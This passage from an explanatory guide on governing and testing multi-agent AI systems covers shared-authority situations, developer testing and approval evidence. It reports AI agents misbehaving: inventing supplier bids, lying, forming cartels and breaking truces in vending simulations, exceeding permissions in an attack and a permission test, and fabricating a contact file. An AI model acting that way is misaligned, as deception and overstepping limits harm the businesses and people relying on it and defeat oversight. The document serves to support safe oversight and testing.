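- *Records of where things came from.* A label showing that Sonnet had created the contact file itself, with no source, would have made it poor evidence that the list existed.
- *A log of everything, with regular reviews.* Reviewers can look for strange patterns and add a gate when they find a new kind of failure.

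These measures often work only after some harm is done. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, should therefore be checked before they run, even if no one has foreseen a conflict.

### One authority or several

The server example assumes that one company controls all three agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, made the same assumption and still concluded that a collection of safe agents may not be safe as a collection. The 2026 report for the Australian government extends the analysis to agents with different owners. It distinguishes three situations by the rules that the agents have in common, and the server example looks different in each:

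- *One organization governs every agent.* The company can install the gate, remove the agents' other routes to the servers and test everything together.
- *Several organizations agree on shared rules.* If another company owns one of the servers, the two have to agree on what "up" means, who runs the gate, who pays for an outage and how to settle disputes. Each can inspect only its own agents.
- *No common authority exists.* An unknown agent on the internet has accepted no rules, and its owner may be impossible to identify. The company should treat its requests as potentially hostile and give it no way to shut anything down.

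A company can easily be wrong about which situation it is in. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't control. Two employees' AI assistants can also affect each other through a shared calendar or document, even though nobody meant to build a multi-agent system.

Testing is harder when the agents have different owners, because no company can put the others' agents in its own test environment. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared rules require joint tests. Without joint tests, a company can write its own versions of the other agents, but the results then depend on how closely those versions match the real agents.

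As of mid-2026, few companies were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of their business, according to the industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted. Most used agents inside the company for work that people or software could check, or gave customer-facing agents very narrow tasks. Where several agents handled a customer's request, they usually worked one after another. These arrangements avoid many joint failures, but they also leave little experience with interacting agents to learn from.

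### What developers test and publish

AI developers publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, but these contain very little about groups of agents. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples. One was a set of basic tests of what agents can do together, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending machine businesses.

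Even tests like these may not reveal joint failures. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds in a Vending-Bench simulation. Each of these actions would be unacceptable whatever the other agents were doing. A developer who looked only for such behavior would miss the problem with the three maintenance agents, which do nothing wrong individually.

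After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test as described involves a single model. In the attack, some agents justified continuing by pointing out that others were doing the same, so a model that respects its limits when alone might not do so when other agents are exceeding theirs.

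Developers can test agents as a group, as Anthropic has done in its research. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, but each agent also had information the others lacked that pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A company that replaced one reviewer with a committee of four could therefore make much worse decisions.

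Public information about finished products is even scarcer. The AI Agent Index found that only four of its 30 agents had their own system cards. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no third-party testing. The gaps are concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. These figures go up to the end of 2025, and some developers may have published more since. Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results, but buyers can't rely on results they can't see.

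### Evidence to demand before approval

Someone who has to approve a group of agents should ask for the following:

- **The joint property in writing**, with a measurement that two reviewers would apply in the same way.
- **A list of the agents, their owners and their access** to each shared resource, including administrator accounts, helpers and outside agents.
- **A proof or complete count** showing that no permitted combination of actions breaks the property, with its assumptions stated. If nobody can provide one, the application should say so.
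- **Tests of the whole group** with the same models, instructions and tools that the company will use. They should start with a few agents and limited permissions, and include a case in which every agent starts at once.
- **Tests with faults**, in which an agent crashes, stalls or disobeys, and messages arrive late, get lost or contradict each other.
- **The number of runs and the failures found.** Even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. A deliberate search for failures should accompany the random runs, and engineers should be able to replay each failure.
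- **A demonstration of the fallback.** Someone should turn off the gate and confirm that all the servers stay on.
- **One order of precedence**, tested by having two overseers give conflicting instructions.
- **A test of the human reviewers.** Reid and colleagues suggest planting known bad actions among the real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.
- **A sample of the log** from which someone outside the project can work out what each agent did and in what order.

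A small group that can only rename files doesn't need all of this, but for a group that can take down a hospital's servers, a missing item is a good reason to refuse.

### Changes that require new tests

An approval covers the group that the company tested, so these changes should trigger new tests:

- **A new model, or new training for the same model.** Anthropic traced the lying and cartels it had observed in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left the responsible training out for Opus 4.8.
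- **More agents.** When Anthropic increased the number of agents building a computer game from 10 to 80, the share of their changes that made it into the finished program fell, and it fell steeply for two older models.
- **A new tool, permission or way to communicate**, even if only one agent gets it.
- **New instructions or a new division of work.**
- **Different timing**, such as a slower model that takes longer between checking and acting, or an alert that wakes every agent together.
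- **A new owner or outside agent**, including an AI agent that takes the place of a human customer.
- **A failure or near miss**, in this group or in a similar one elsewhere.

When an agent's model changes, the company has to repeat its tests of how the agents behave together. It doesn't have to redo the proof for the server gate as long as the agents still can't get around the gate, because the proof doesn't depend on which models the agents use.

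The group's environment can also change while the group stays the same. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few other agents and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same places. Nothing changed inside the company to prompt a new test, so every approval should also have an expiry date.
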